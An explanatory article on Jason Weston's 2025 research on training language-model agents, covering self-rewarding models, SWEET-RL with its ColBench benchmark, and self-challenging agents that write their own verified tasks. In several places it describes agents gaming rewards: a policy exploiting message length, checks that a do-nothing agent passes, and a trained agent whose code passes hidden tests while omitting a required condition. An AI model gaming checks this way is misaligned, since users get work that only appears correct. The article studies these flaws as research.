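# Jason Weston's 2025 work on training AI agents: SWEET-RL and Self-Challenging Language Model Agents

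## What did self-improving language models lack when they became agents?

Jason Weston is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. In 2008 he and Ronan Collobert published a paper on training one neural network for many language tasks. His recent work includes methods for having language models produce part of their own training material. Meta's profile, *Jason Weston*, also lists a visiting professorship at New York University and a Test of Time Award for the 2008 paper.

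In 2025 Weston co-authored two papers that extend the recent work to agents. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, calling software tools or talking to a user, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Meta released in March with its code and data, trains an agent to work with a person on programs and web pages. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), an agent writes its own practice tasks. That paper came out in June and appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

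Yifei Zhou of UC Berkeley is first author of both SWEET-RL and Self-Challenging Language Model Agents, and did the work at Meta. Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Weston are co-authors on both papers, and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Xian Li share the advising role. Song Jiang and Yuandong Tian joined them for SWEET-RL. The results are these groups' joint work, and Weston's name here mainly identifies the research program they fit into.

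### Self-rewarding language models

That program took shape in January 2024 with *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). At the time, developers usually turned a raw language model into an assistant by having people compare pairs of answers, training a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people would prefer, and then training the language model to score well with it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues objected that the human comparisons limit the quality of the training signal and that the reward model stays frozen while the language model improves. They instead had one model both write the answers and judge them.

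They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written exchanges plus 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Then a loop started:

1. A model writes a new prompt in the style of the human examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to it.
3. The same model grades each answer out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average counts.
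4. The best and worst answers form a pair, and the model trains on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two responses without a separate reward model.

The improved model then answers and grades in the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The model's agreement with humans on which of two answers was better also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although nobody had added new grading examples.

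Yuan and colleagues note that some of the win rate may come from length, since the answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds and graders tend to prefer long ones. However, their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts agreed in direction with GPT-4's. They ran only two rounds of DPO in a single setting and expect the effect to level off.

In this set-up, every training prompt called for a single answer, with no conversation and no tools. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the prompts in the main experiments, and only an appendix tested a version in which the model in training wrote its own. So grading was the main part of the loop that the model took over. Inventing prompts was a side matter because it is easy to do for a chat model, though not for an agent.

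### What changes when a model acts

A customer-service agent at an online shop might get a message from a customer whose lamp arrived broken and who wants a refund. The agent has tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds, but it does not know who the customer is, so it asks for an email address. It looks up the address and finds two orders, each with a lamp. It asks which lamp broke, checks that the order is still within the return period, issues the refund and says goodbye.

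A turn is one action together with the response it gets from the customer or a tool. A trajectory is the full record from the complaint to the goodbye. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed so far. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. In this example, it is 1 if the shop's database ends up with the right refund on the right order, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning runs the policy on many tasks, computes the reward for each attempt, and adjusts the model to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

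Zhou and colleagues write the interaction in the self-challenging paper roughly as follows:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_{0:t+1},\, a_{1:t}), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ chooses its next action $a_{t+1}$ based on all the observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far. The environment has a state $s$, such as the contents of the order database, which each action updates according to the rule $\mathcal{T}$. The attempt ends after $T$ steps, and a check for the task $c$ then gives the reward $R_c(s_T, a_T)$, which depends on the final state and the final answer.

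The policy observes only what the tools and the customer report, not $s$ itself, so the agent in the example has to ask questions. Its actions also change $s$, so a refund to the wrong card remains in place even if the agent finds the mistake two turns later.

The reward depends on $s$ too, which is a problem for the 2024 recipe because a self-rewarding model grades an answer by reading it. For an essay or an explanation, nearly everything worth grading is in the text. But a support conversation can read well and end with a polite confirmation even though the database shows no refund.

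Models that were decent at chat were poor at agent tasks. Both 2025 papers train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Tau-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that it completed 8.9% of retail tasks and 2.5% of airline tasks in one attempt. The 70-billion-parameter version completed 34.6% and 9.2%. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but they were the starting point of the work.

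### Tasks that somebody can check

Reinforcement learning needs many practice tasks. A chat model can practise on nearly any prompt, because a request like "Write a poem about rain" can always be met. An agent's task, such as "Refund the lamp on order 4471", can be impossible. The order may not exist, the return period may have passed, or the shop may have no tool for refunding part of an order. An agent that trains on an impossible task gets a reward of 0 however well it acts.

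A bad check can also reward failure. If it only confirms that order 4471 is still in the database, an agent that does nothing gets a reward of 1. Zhou and colleagues expect both kinds of error whenever a language model invents tasks without safeguards, because the model must already be a competent agent to learn what the environment permits. Enough of these tasks would turn the training signal into noise.

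Human annotators solve this problem by trying the tools, seeing what is possible, and then writing a goal. That works, but it is slow and expensive, and someone has to repeat it for each new set of tools. Before 2025, several groups had automated the job for particular environments, such as web browsing or fixing reported software bugs. Others had asked a language model to read each trajectory and decide whether it succeeded. Zhou and colleagues accept this approach for fairly basic tasks, but object that it does not improve the tasks themselves.

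SWEET-RL shows how much work it can take to prepare a pool of tasks. Before they could compare training methods, Zhou and colleagues had to build a benchmark with more than 10,000 tasks. For the programming half, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short Python functions with descriptions and tests, and the researchers kept a task only if its function passed the tests. They then inspected the held-out test tasks by hand. This pipeline is sensible, but it produces only Python functions.

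*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* addresses this gap by having the agent explore a set of tools, then write a task for itself and code to check the outcome. This task format is called Code-as-Task.

### One reward for many turns

Suppose the tasks and checks exist. The agent still learns only at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded, and the simplest method of reinforcement learning, REINFORCE, shows why that is a weak lesson. For one task, it adjusts the policy to minimise

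$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ R \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_{0:t},\, a_{0:t-1}) \right]$$

where the expectation runs over the policy's own attempts. The reward $R$ stands outside the sum, so one number multiplies every turn. If the refund goes through, the question about which lamp broke gets a push upwards, and so does a pointless second lookup of the same order. If the refund fails, $R$ is 0 and the whole attempt drops out, good turns included.

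Over enough attempts this averages out, because useful turns show up more often in successes than useless ones do, but it can take a lot of attempts. If an agent gets each turn of a ten-turn task right 90% of the time, independently, and a single mistake spoils the result, it succeeds about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). A failed attempt contains on average about eight and a half good turns and one and a half bad ones, and nobody can tell which are which from the final score of 0, a problem that gets worse as tasks get longer.

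Credit assignment is the problem of working out which turns of a trajectory caused its success or failure. Hidden information makes it harder. When the agent asks which lamp broke, the question doesn't change the database or earn an immediate reward, yet the rest of the attempt depends on the answer. A training method that undervalues such questions will produce an agent that guesses. Zhou and colleagues focus on this case in the SWEET-RL paper, where the agent starts with a vague description of a program or page and must get the details from its partner.

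One obvious approach was to apply a method built for single answers, such as DPO, to whole trajectories, but that doesn't evaluate each turn separately. Another was to train a value function, which predicts from any point in the conversation how much reward is still to come. In a language model, this normally means adding a numerical output to a network pretrained only to predict words, and Zhou and colleagues found that it generalized poorly to new tasks when training data was limited. Data is almost always limited when the agent converses with real people. The researchers therefore work offline, from a fixed set of recorded interactions, which makes methods that need many attempts even less practical.

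SWEET-RL addresses this second gap by training a critic, a separate model that scores each turn and can use information hidden from the agent, such as the reference solution.

Each paper leaves open the problem that the other addresses. SWEET-RL needs an existing set of tasks with reference solutions. In its main experiments, the self-challenging agent learns from a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each task.

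### Where Weston places the work

Weston gave two talks on this research in December 2025. The first, *Self-challenging agents can improve their own reasoning*, was a 20-minute keynote on December 7 in a NeurIPS competition session on games and theory of mind for language-model agents. The second was a seminar at Columbia University five days later, and its abstract is the more useful statement of the research.

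In *Self-Improvement of LLMs*, Weston (2025) writes that learning algorithms have classically updated a model's weights but not the training data, the loss function or the algorithm itself. Weston argues that a fully intelligent system will improve every part of itself. The abstract names three steps in that direction: models create their own training data (self-challenging), train on that data with themselves as the reward model (self-rewarding), and train to give better rewards (meta-rewarding).

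SWEET-RL fits none of the three. Its critic learns using reference solutions from outside the agent, so it is better seen as a tool a self-improving agent would need than as an example of self-improvement.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a position paper that mainly argues for AI that improves together with human researchers, gives a finer classification. Its table of kinds of self-improvement puts Self-Challenging Agents among methods that change a model's weights and training data but not its objective. Self-rewarding models are in the next row, where the objective changes too. The boundary between the two rows is blurred, because a self-challenging agent writes the code that checks its work. The output of that code is the reward, so the agent also partly determines its own objective.

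The latest paper in the program is *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), which still lists Weston at FAIR. It applies the idea to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model ordinarily just learns to predict the next word of existing text. A finished model rewrites passages of that text and judges the new model's continuations, and the new model trains on those judgments. Tan and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model this way and report relative gains of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety over the standard method.

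The term "self-improving" fits these experiments only loosely, because the model in training has 1.4 billion parameters and the models that judge it have 8 billion and 120 billion. The justification given is that the finished model would typically come from a previous round of the same cycle. The self-challenging paper fits the term better, at least in the experiments it labels self-improvement, where the same 8-billion-parameter model writes the tasks, attempts them and learns from the results.

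## How can an agent learn which turn of a conversation helped?

SWEET-RL stands for reinforcement learning with step-wise evaluation from training-time information. To develop and test it, Zhou and colleagues built the Collaborative Agent Benchmark (ColBench), a benchmark of conversations in which a good early question decides the result and a program can check that result.

### ColBench

Half of ColBench is backend programming. The agent gets a short request for a Python function, which gives the function's name and inputs but omits many of the details. In one test task, the user wants a function that decides whether a government should recognize a tribe, but doesn't say which documents the tribe must supply. The agent has at most ten rounds to ask questions and submit its code. The functions are up to 50 lines long. The agent succeeds if its code passes ten hidden unit tests, each of which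 checks the function's output for a given input. There are 10,000 training tasks and 1,000 test tasks.

The other half is frontend design, in which the agent builds a web page from a brief description. Each round, the agent can show one draft to the user, who sees it as an image and describes how it differs from the page they have in mind. The score is the similarity between an image of the final page and an image of the reference page.

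Language models play the user, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used for programming and Qwen2-VL-72B, which can read images, for design. These simulators have access to the reference solution, which the agent does not, so they can answer the agent's questions from it. Without the solution, they would have to make up the details missing from the vague request, and those details could contradict the hidden tests. According to the instructions that come with the code, a smaller model can play the user, but the results may then differ from the published ones.

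### A critic that knows the answer

SWEET-RL starts with recorded conversations, including about 15,000 for programming, that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced before SWEET-RL training. It uses them to train the critic, which has access to the reference solution and is used only during training. The solution is the "training-time information" in the method's name, and it makes the critic's task much easier than the agent's. For example, if the correct function handles duplicate entries in a particular way, the critic can identify a question about duplicates as useful.

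The critic's score should estimate the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. But the recordings contain no scores for single turns, only a result for each conversation. So the researchers pair two recorded conversations on the same task, one with a higher reward ($\tau^+$) and one with a lower reward ($\tau^-$), and train the critic to give the better one a higher total. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into the probability that one item beats another:

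$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\sum_t A_\theta(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) \;-\; \beta\sum_t A_\theta(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's message, and $c$ is the reference solution. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1 in the experiments.

To get $A_\theta$, SWEET-RL does not add a numerical output to the model, as a value function would, but reads the score off the probabilities that the model gives to words:

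$$A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l \mid o_t, a_t^{<l}, c)}$$

The message has $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $\pi_\theta$ is the critic, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. A message scores well if the critic assigns it a higher probability than the frozen copy does. Dividing by $L$ stops long messages from getting extreme scores just because more token scores are added together.

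The numbers in this example are made up. A shop owner wants a function that totals an order, and the reference solution subtracts the discount before adding tax. In one conversation, the agent asks about the currency, asks whether the discount comes before tax, and submits correct code. In another, it asks about the currency and then wrongly guesses that tax comes first. Suppose the discount question has eight tokens, whose log-probabilities sum to −12 under the frozen copy and −8 under the critic. Its advantage is (−8 + 12) / 8 = 0.5. If the other two turns of the good conversation score 0.1 and 0.2, the conversation's total is 0.8. If the two turns of the bad one score 0.1 and −0.4, its total is −0.3. With $\beta$ set to 1, the critic gives a probability of $\sigma(1.1) \approx 0.75$ that the good conversation is the better one, and the loss is 0.29. Before training, the critic and the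 frozen copy are identical, so every advantage is 0 and the loss is 0.69.

Without $c$ and the division by $L$, this would be multi-turn DPO, the main competing method, which trains the agent itself to favour the better of two whole conversations. SWEET-RL needs a second stage because a model that relies on the hidden solution can't serve as the agent.

In the second stage, the policy writes 16 possible messages at a given point in a recorded conversation. The critic ranks them, and the code forms pairs of a higher-ranked message $a^+$ and a lower-ranked one $a^-$. The policy $\pi_\phi$ then trains on these pairs with the standard DPO loss:

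$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a^+\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid o_t)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(a^-\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid o_t)}\right)$$

(The paper prints a ratio of logarithms where the formula here has the logarithm of a ratio. That looks like a mistake, and the released code runs a DPO training script.) The policy never sees $c$. The critic scores each of the 16 messages without continuing the conversation, so nobody has to answer them. This avoids a lot of simulation, and would save even more effort if the user were a person.

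Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a user wants a function that finds symmetric objects, and they compare two possible next messages. The first is a confusing pair of questions about objects with several axes of symmetry. The second asks whether the returned list should contain duplicates, which turns out to matter. A language model used as a judge ranked the first message higher, and a value function gave it a 97% chance of success, although it was only the second turn of ten. SWEET-RL's critic rated the question about duplicates higher. This is one hand-picked case, but it shows the kind of error the critic is meant to avoid.

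### How far the theory supports the method

Zhou and colleagues offer two lemmas in support. The first is meant to justify learning advantages from whole-conversation results. It states that the advantages along a trajectory add up to its total reward $R$, provided that the same action in the same situation always gets the same response. The sum is slightly off. An advantage is the reward the policy can expect after an action minus the reward it could expect before, so in a sum over turns the intermediate expectations cancel and the first one remains:

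$$\sum_t A^\pi(o_t, a_t, c) = R - V^\pi(o_1, c)$$

The leftover term $V^\pi(o_1, c)$ is the policy's expected reward at the start of the task. Omitting it does not affect SWEET-RL, because both conversations in a pair start from the same request with the same solution, so the term cancels when the loss subtracts one total from the other. It would not cancel for conversations on different tasks, so the lemma is too general as written.

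The assumption about responses is harder to defend. A simulated user can answer the same question precisely in one conversation and vaguely in another. Some of the difference in reward is then due to luck, and the critic may credit a question for an answer that happened to be good. This should average out over many pairs, but that requires more data.

A bigger problem is that the lemma does not distinguish the advantages from the raw rewards. If both give the same loss, then a critic that gives the whole reward to the last turn and 0 to every other turn fits the comparisons as well as one that credits the turns that helped. So minimizing the loss does not ensure correct credit assignment. If the critic does learn which questions help, it does so because of how a language model generalizes across thousands of conversations, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

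The second lemma addresses the fact that the critic is given the solution and the policy isn't. For any one task the critic may favour a lucky guess, but averaged over all the tasks that fit the conversation so far, its scores give the correct direction for a policy gradient, an update that weights each action by its advantage. The proof holds for that kind of update, but SWEET-RL trains its policy with DPO, which uses only which of two messages scored higher, not by how much. Suppose guessing a detail has an advantage of 1 in nine tasks out of ten and −10 in the tenth, while asking always has an advantage of 0. Guessing is worse on average, at −0.1, but it scores higher in nine comparisons out of ten, so DPO would train the agent to guess. Such extreme cases can't come up often in ColBench, where rewards lie in a narrow range, but the lemma doesn't rule out milder ones.

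### Results

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and measured how often its code passed all the hidden tests.

| Method | Success in backend programming |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% |
| Rejection fine-tuning (imitating only successful conversations) | 28.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
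| SWEET-RL, critic without length normalization | 3.6% |

With 1,000 test tasks, the six-point lead over multi-turn DPO is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks. A second training run could still produce a different gap. In frontend design, SWEET-RL nearly matched GPT-4o, with a win rate of 48.2% against it. In programming, the small model matched GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the other models in the comparison have long been superseded. The method also helped a larger model, raising the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 35.0% to 45.6%.

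A critic without the reference solution does worse than multi-turn DPO, which has no separate critic. Scoring single turns therefore doesn't help by itself in this setting, and the gain depends on giving the critic the reference solution. Leaving out the division by length does far more damage, and makes the model perform well below where it started. This is probably because the ranking then depends mostly on message length, and the policy learns to write messages of whatever length ranks highest.

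SWEET-RL was also weaker when it had few recorded conversations to learn from, which is a drawback for a method meant to learn from conversations that are hard to collect. Its critic has to become reliable before it can help train the policy, a step that multi-turn DPO doesn't need. All the recordings came from the untrained model, so the policy wasn't trained on situations that only a better agent would reach.

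In the task about recognizing a tribe, the untrained Llama asked two rounds of questions and GPT-4o asked three, and both submitted code that failed. The trained Llama asked four rounds, and its code passed. However, the user had told it that the tribe must meet an ancestry ratio, and its final function leaves that condition out. Both failing programs included the condition, with the correct threshold of 25%. The simulated user had revealed the threshold to those two agents but claimed not to know it when the trained one asked. The hidden tests evidently did not check the condition. The agent did learn to ask more before answering, but a pass in ColBench doesn't always mean that the user got the function they wanted.

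### Credit without a reference solution

A task in ColBench uses its reference solution three times: the simulated user answers from it, the hidden tests depend on it, and the critic reads it. Later work removes the last of these uses. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, score a turn by how much the user's reply affects what the agent does next. They take the agent's actual next message and compute its probability twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with a placeholder, "No information found", in its place:

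$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far (including the agent's question), $o_t$ is the reply, $\varnothing$ is the placeholder, and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the next message. Like SWEET-RL's advantage, the formula averages a difference of log-probabilities over the tokens of a message. SWEET-RL compares two models on the same conversation, while InfoPO uses one model and compares two versions of the conversation.

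This score measures influence, and a misleading reply can influence the agent as much as a helpful one. Kong and colleagues therefore combine it with the final reward, and give it the most weight when several attempts at the same task all end with about the same result. At the start of training on ColBench, roughly a third of the groups of attempts ended this way, and a method that only compares final rewards would have learned nothing from them. Kong and colleagues also checked whether the agent had learned to raise its score by asking vague, open-ended questions. Among the highest-scoring tenth of turns, 58.8% were specific questions about the task and 12.4% were generic ones.

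On ColBench's programming tasks, InfoPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 14.0% to 42.6% and Qwen3-4B from 15.3% to 43.9%. When Kong and colleagues trained on the influence score alone, without the final reward, the two models reached only 34.2% and 28.5%. InfoPO's scores are not comparable with SWEET-RL's 40.4% because GPT-4o-mini played the user, the base models were different, and the agents practised in live conversations instead of learning from recordings. The experiments did not include SWEET-RL as a baseline, so it is unclear how much a critic with the reference solution adds to a method like this.

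The same experiments included newer commercial models without training on the task. GPT-4.1 scored 40.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 38.2%, about the same as GPT-4o in early 2025. General progress in coding seems to have done little for these scores, perhaps because an agent can't write the correct function if it doesn't ask about a detail or the user doesn't reveal it.

### Simulated users and real ones

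SWEET-RL's agents were trained and tested only with simulated users, and one of the printed conversations shows that such a user can contradict itself. The agent is designing a page for a creative agency. The simulator is given a picture of a reference page, which never changes, and is supposed to describe how each draft differs from it. But it describes the reference page's button as purple, then blue, then purple, then blue, then purple again. It places the text in the centre, then on the right, in the centre, on the left and in the centre again. The agent follows each correction and ends with a similarity of 0.883.

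The largest comparison with real people comes from a different team, at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from the customer-service benchmark Tau-Bench, and ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

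The transcripts suggest why. Simulators tended to put names, email addresses and order numbers in their first messages, while people more often began by asking for something like help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more, while simulators politely tried another approach. An agent that learns from simulators like these gets little practice at drawing information out of someone who is brief or annoyed, which is the skill SWEET-RL is supposed to teach.

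Other studies found errors in the same direction. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions, and that they are especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that overly cooperative simulators make assistants look better than they are, and introduces UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users. Special training has not solved the problem. On Zhou, Sun and colleagues' 100-point index of resemblance to real customers, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, below GPT-4o at 71.2 and the best simulator at 76.0. People compared with other people scored 92.7.

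Simulated users do better at ranking assistants. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and language models about mathematics tutoring and writing documents for *SimulatorArena*. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks (1 would be perfect agreement). *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling emotional conversations, found correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 between human rankings of models and those from two simulators, but each simulator was biased towards its own underlying model. ColBench is less exposed to that bias because it scores agents with unit tests and image similarity, although its simulated programming user and the agents in training are all Llama models.

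For SWEET-RL, this makes the order of the methods more believable than the success rates. Even the order is less certain than these correlations suggest, because the studies ranked assistants that were already trained, while SWEET-RL's agents learned from conversations with the same simulator that was later used to test them. They may have picked up habits that suit only that simulator, such as sending several detailed questions at once. When Kong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user at test time, InfoPO's average score on ColBench rose slightly, from 0.480 to 0.502. That is reassuring about swapping one model for another, but the test didn't involve people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also warn that their own findings may not carry over to coding. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard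 tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For ColBench, that would mean giving a few hundred of the programming tasks to human partners and checking whether SWEET-RL still beats multi-turn DPO.

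## How can an agent write its own training tasks?

The researchers had to prepare the tasks for ColBench. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, the agent explores a set of tools and writes its own tasks, in a role called the challenger. It then attempts them as the executor and learns from the results.

### Writing a task and checking it

One of the test environments in the paper is a simulated online shop. The challenger gets a customer's ID and a description of the shop's tools, then looks around. In an example that Zhou and colleagues print, it opens the customer's account, then an order, then the details of a product in that order, and only then writes a task about exchanging it. The result is a Code-as-Task, which has four parts. In the paper's main example, a customer wants to return a skateboard:

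1. The instruction gives the customer's name (Olivia Nguyen) and email address, and says to return the skateboard from order #W112 through a particular PayPal account. It goes to the simulated customer, who then writes to the executor.
2. The verification function reads the order from the database after the attempt and returns success or failure.
3. The example solution is code that carries out the request. A return takes a single tool call with the order number, the item number and the payment method.
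4. The three failure cases are near misses that should not pass, such as the same call with the wrong item number.

In condensed form, the verification function for the skateboard is:

```python
order = get_order_details("#W112")
success = (order["return_items"][0] == "6843647669"
           and order["return_payment_method_id"] == "paypal_77")
```

An automatic checker resets the database and tests these parts against each other. All the code must run, the example solution must pass the verification function, and every failure case must fail it. If any check fails, the checker returns the error message and the challenger revises the task. These checks catch a task that refers to an order that doesn't exist, because the solution can't succeed, and a verification function that accepts anything, because the failure cases pass.

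The filter rejects most draft tasks. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote shop tasks, 47.7% passed if the only requirement was a verification function that ran. Also requiring a working example solution cut this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases cut it to 5.2%. At that rate, 800 usable tasks take about 15,000 drafts. Writing the shop tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, longer than the executor's attempts (24 hours) or the fine-tuning (3 hours). The filter also made the smaller model's tasks more alike, judging by the length of their solutions, but it did not do this to tasks from the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

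Later work supports the requirement for a working solution. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests verifiers written by agents, traces 87.9–96.0% of wrongful rejections to verifiers that reject every answer, an error that a working example solution would expose. But the failure cases catch only the mistakes they include. The skateboard function checks only the first returned item, so an executor that also returned another item from the order could pass. *UI-Mate* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds an explicit rule that the untouched starting state must fail.

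### Learning from the attempts

The training set had 800 tasks with 15 attempts each, for a total of 12,000 trajectories. For shop tasks, the researchers removed the order number from the instruction so that the executor had to identify the customer and find the order. The verification function gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

With rewards like these, failed attempts drop out of the REINFORCE loss. For $N$ recorded attempts with rewards $R_i$, what remains is

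$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1}\;\sum_t \log \pi(a_t^i \mid o_{0:t}^i, a_{0:t-1}^i)$$

This is the ordinary loss for imitating text, applied to the successful trajectories. The method therefore amounts to rejection fine-tuning, one of the baselines SWEET-RL is compared with.

Rejection fine-tuning and REINFORCE match exactly only at the first update, because REINFORCE needs attempts from the current policy, while the executor here makes six passes over attempts recorded before training. Rejection fine-tuning also gives easy tasks more weight, since a task that the model solves in 14 of 15 attempts supplies 14 examples to imitate, while a task that it solves once supplies one.

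Zhou and colleagues test two settings. In self-improvement, the 8-billion-parameter Llama writes the tasks, attempts them and learns from its own successes. It also plays the customer during training, but GPT-4o plays the customer in the final tests. In distillation, the small model still writes the tasks, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempts them and the small model learns to imitate its attempts. These include failed attempts, because they can contain useful steps such as noticing a mistake. Training on only the successful attempts lowered the average result from 32.2% to 27.8%.

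### Two predecessors

The idea of one agent setting tasks for another is older than language-model agents. Sukhbaatar, one of the two advisers on the self-challenging paper, and several co-authors introduced asymmetric self-play in 2017. One agent acts in an environment, and a second agent tries to reach the same end state. The first agent gets more reward when the second struggles, so it looks for tasks that are hard to copy. Its actions prove that the task is possible. In Code-as-Task, the example solution proves this, but the challenger gets no reward for finding hard tasks.

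The main baseline is Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), a 2024 method that Yifei Zhou also led, originally built for web-browsing agents. In PAE, a language model proposes tasks from what it can see at the start, such as the tools' documentation or a website's landing page. It doesn't explore first or write code to check the result. In self-improvement, the same model reads each trajectory and judges whether it succeeded. Success can be hard to define, as in one PAE task for the shop that tells the customer to return "some items" from any delivered orders, exchange the remaining items for others of the same type, and cancel whatever is still pending.

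### Results in four environments

The tests used two existing benchmarks. M³ToolEval supplied Calculation, where the agent uses tools for tasks such as planning trips and decoding messages, and Web Browsing, where it searches a set of synthetic pages for a fact. Scoring in both compares the agent's final answer with a reference. Tau-Bench supplied Retail (the online shop) and Airline, where the database must end up in the right state. The table gives Pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, averaged over four trials.

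| Model and training | Calculation | Web Browsing | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 20.3% | 16.2% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 12.0% |
| Self-improvement, PAE | 27.6% | 14.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Self-improvement, self-challenging | 31.8% | 44.9% | 13.0% | 4.2% | 23.5% |
| Distillation, PAE | 44.3% | 45.6% | 23.7% | 6.7% | 30.1% |
| Distillation, self-challenging | 43.2% | 50.0% | 28.9% | 6.7% | 32.2% |
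| Llama 70B, untrained | 57.3% | 64.0% | 34.6% | 9.2% | 41.3% |

Self-challenging nearly doubled the small model's average, while PAE hardly changed it. Pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, rose from 27.9% to 41.3%, so the model learned to solve more tasks rather than only becoming more consistent on those it could already solve.

The gains varied widely: 28.7 points in Web Browsing, 11.5 in Calculation, 4.1 in Retail and 1.7 in Airline. Web Browsing accounted for about 62% of the total. Without it, the average would have risen from 10.6% to 16.3%, well short of double.

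The test sets were also small. The published percentages fit 48 tasks in Calculation, 34 in Web Browsing, 115 in Retail and 30 in Airline. The gain in Web Browsing, from 22 to 61 successes in 136 attempts, is hard to attribute to luck, but the gain in Airline, from 3 to 5 in 120, could easily be luck. The Airline set was small because Zhou and colleagues removed the 40% of its tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which would leave 30 of an original 50. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, left the airline section of the newer τ²-bench out of their tests because some of its reference answers are wrong.

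Self-challenging led PAE by 10.6 points in self-improvement but only 2.1 in distillation. In distillation, the small model imitates every trajectory whether or not it succeeded, so PAE's unreliable judge doesn't matter. This suggests much of the larger gap in self-improvement came from better rewards. However, a strong teacher may do something sensible even with a vague task, which would hide some of PAE's weakness in distillation. The researchers compared versions of Code-as-Task by inspecting the tasks, not by training a model on each version, so the results don't show how much each part contributed.

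### Online training, more tasks and joint training

Rejection fine-tuning is about the simplest way to use these tasks. On Calculation, it reached 31.8%, while online reinforcement learning, which collects new attempts as the policy changes, reached 43.2%. That matches the small model's score after imitating the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but without help from a stronger model.

One of the online methods was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

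$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With GRPO, if two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The policy therefore learns to avoid what the failures did, which it can't learn from rejection fine-tuning. But GRPO was unstable without careful tuning, and its success rate suddenly fell to 0% at the end of training.

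Adding tasks helped more than adding attempts at each task. With 200 tasks, extra attempts raised success on the training tasks but slightly lowered it on the test tasks. With 400 tasks, extra attempts helped little, and test results improved steadily only with 800. This is a good argument for automatic task writing, although the model still learned more from tasks that the researchers had guided by hand.

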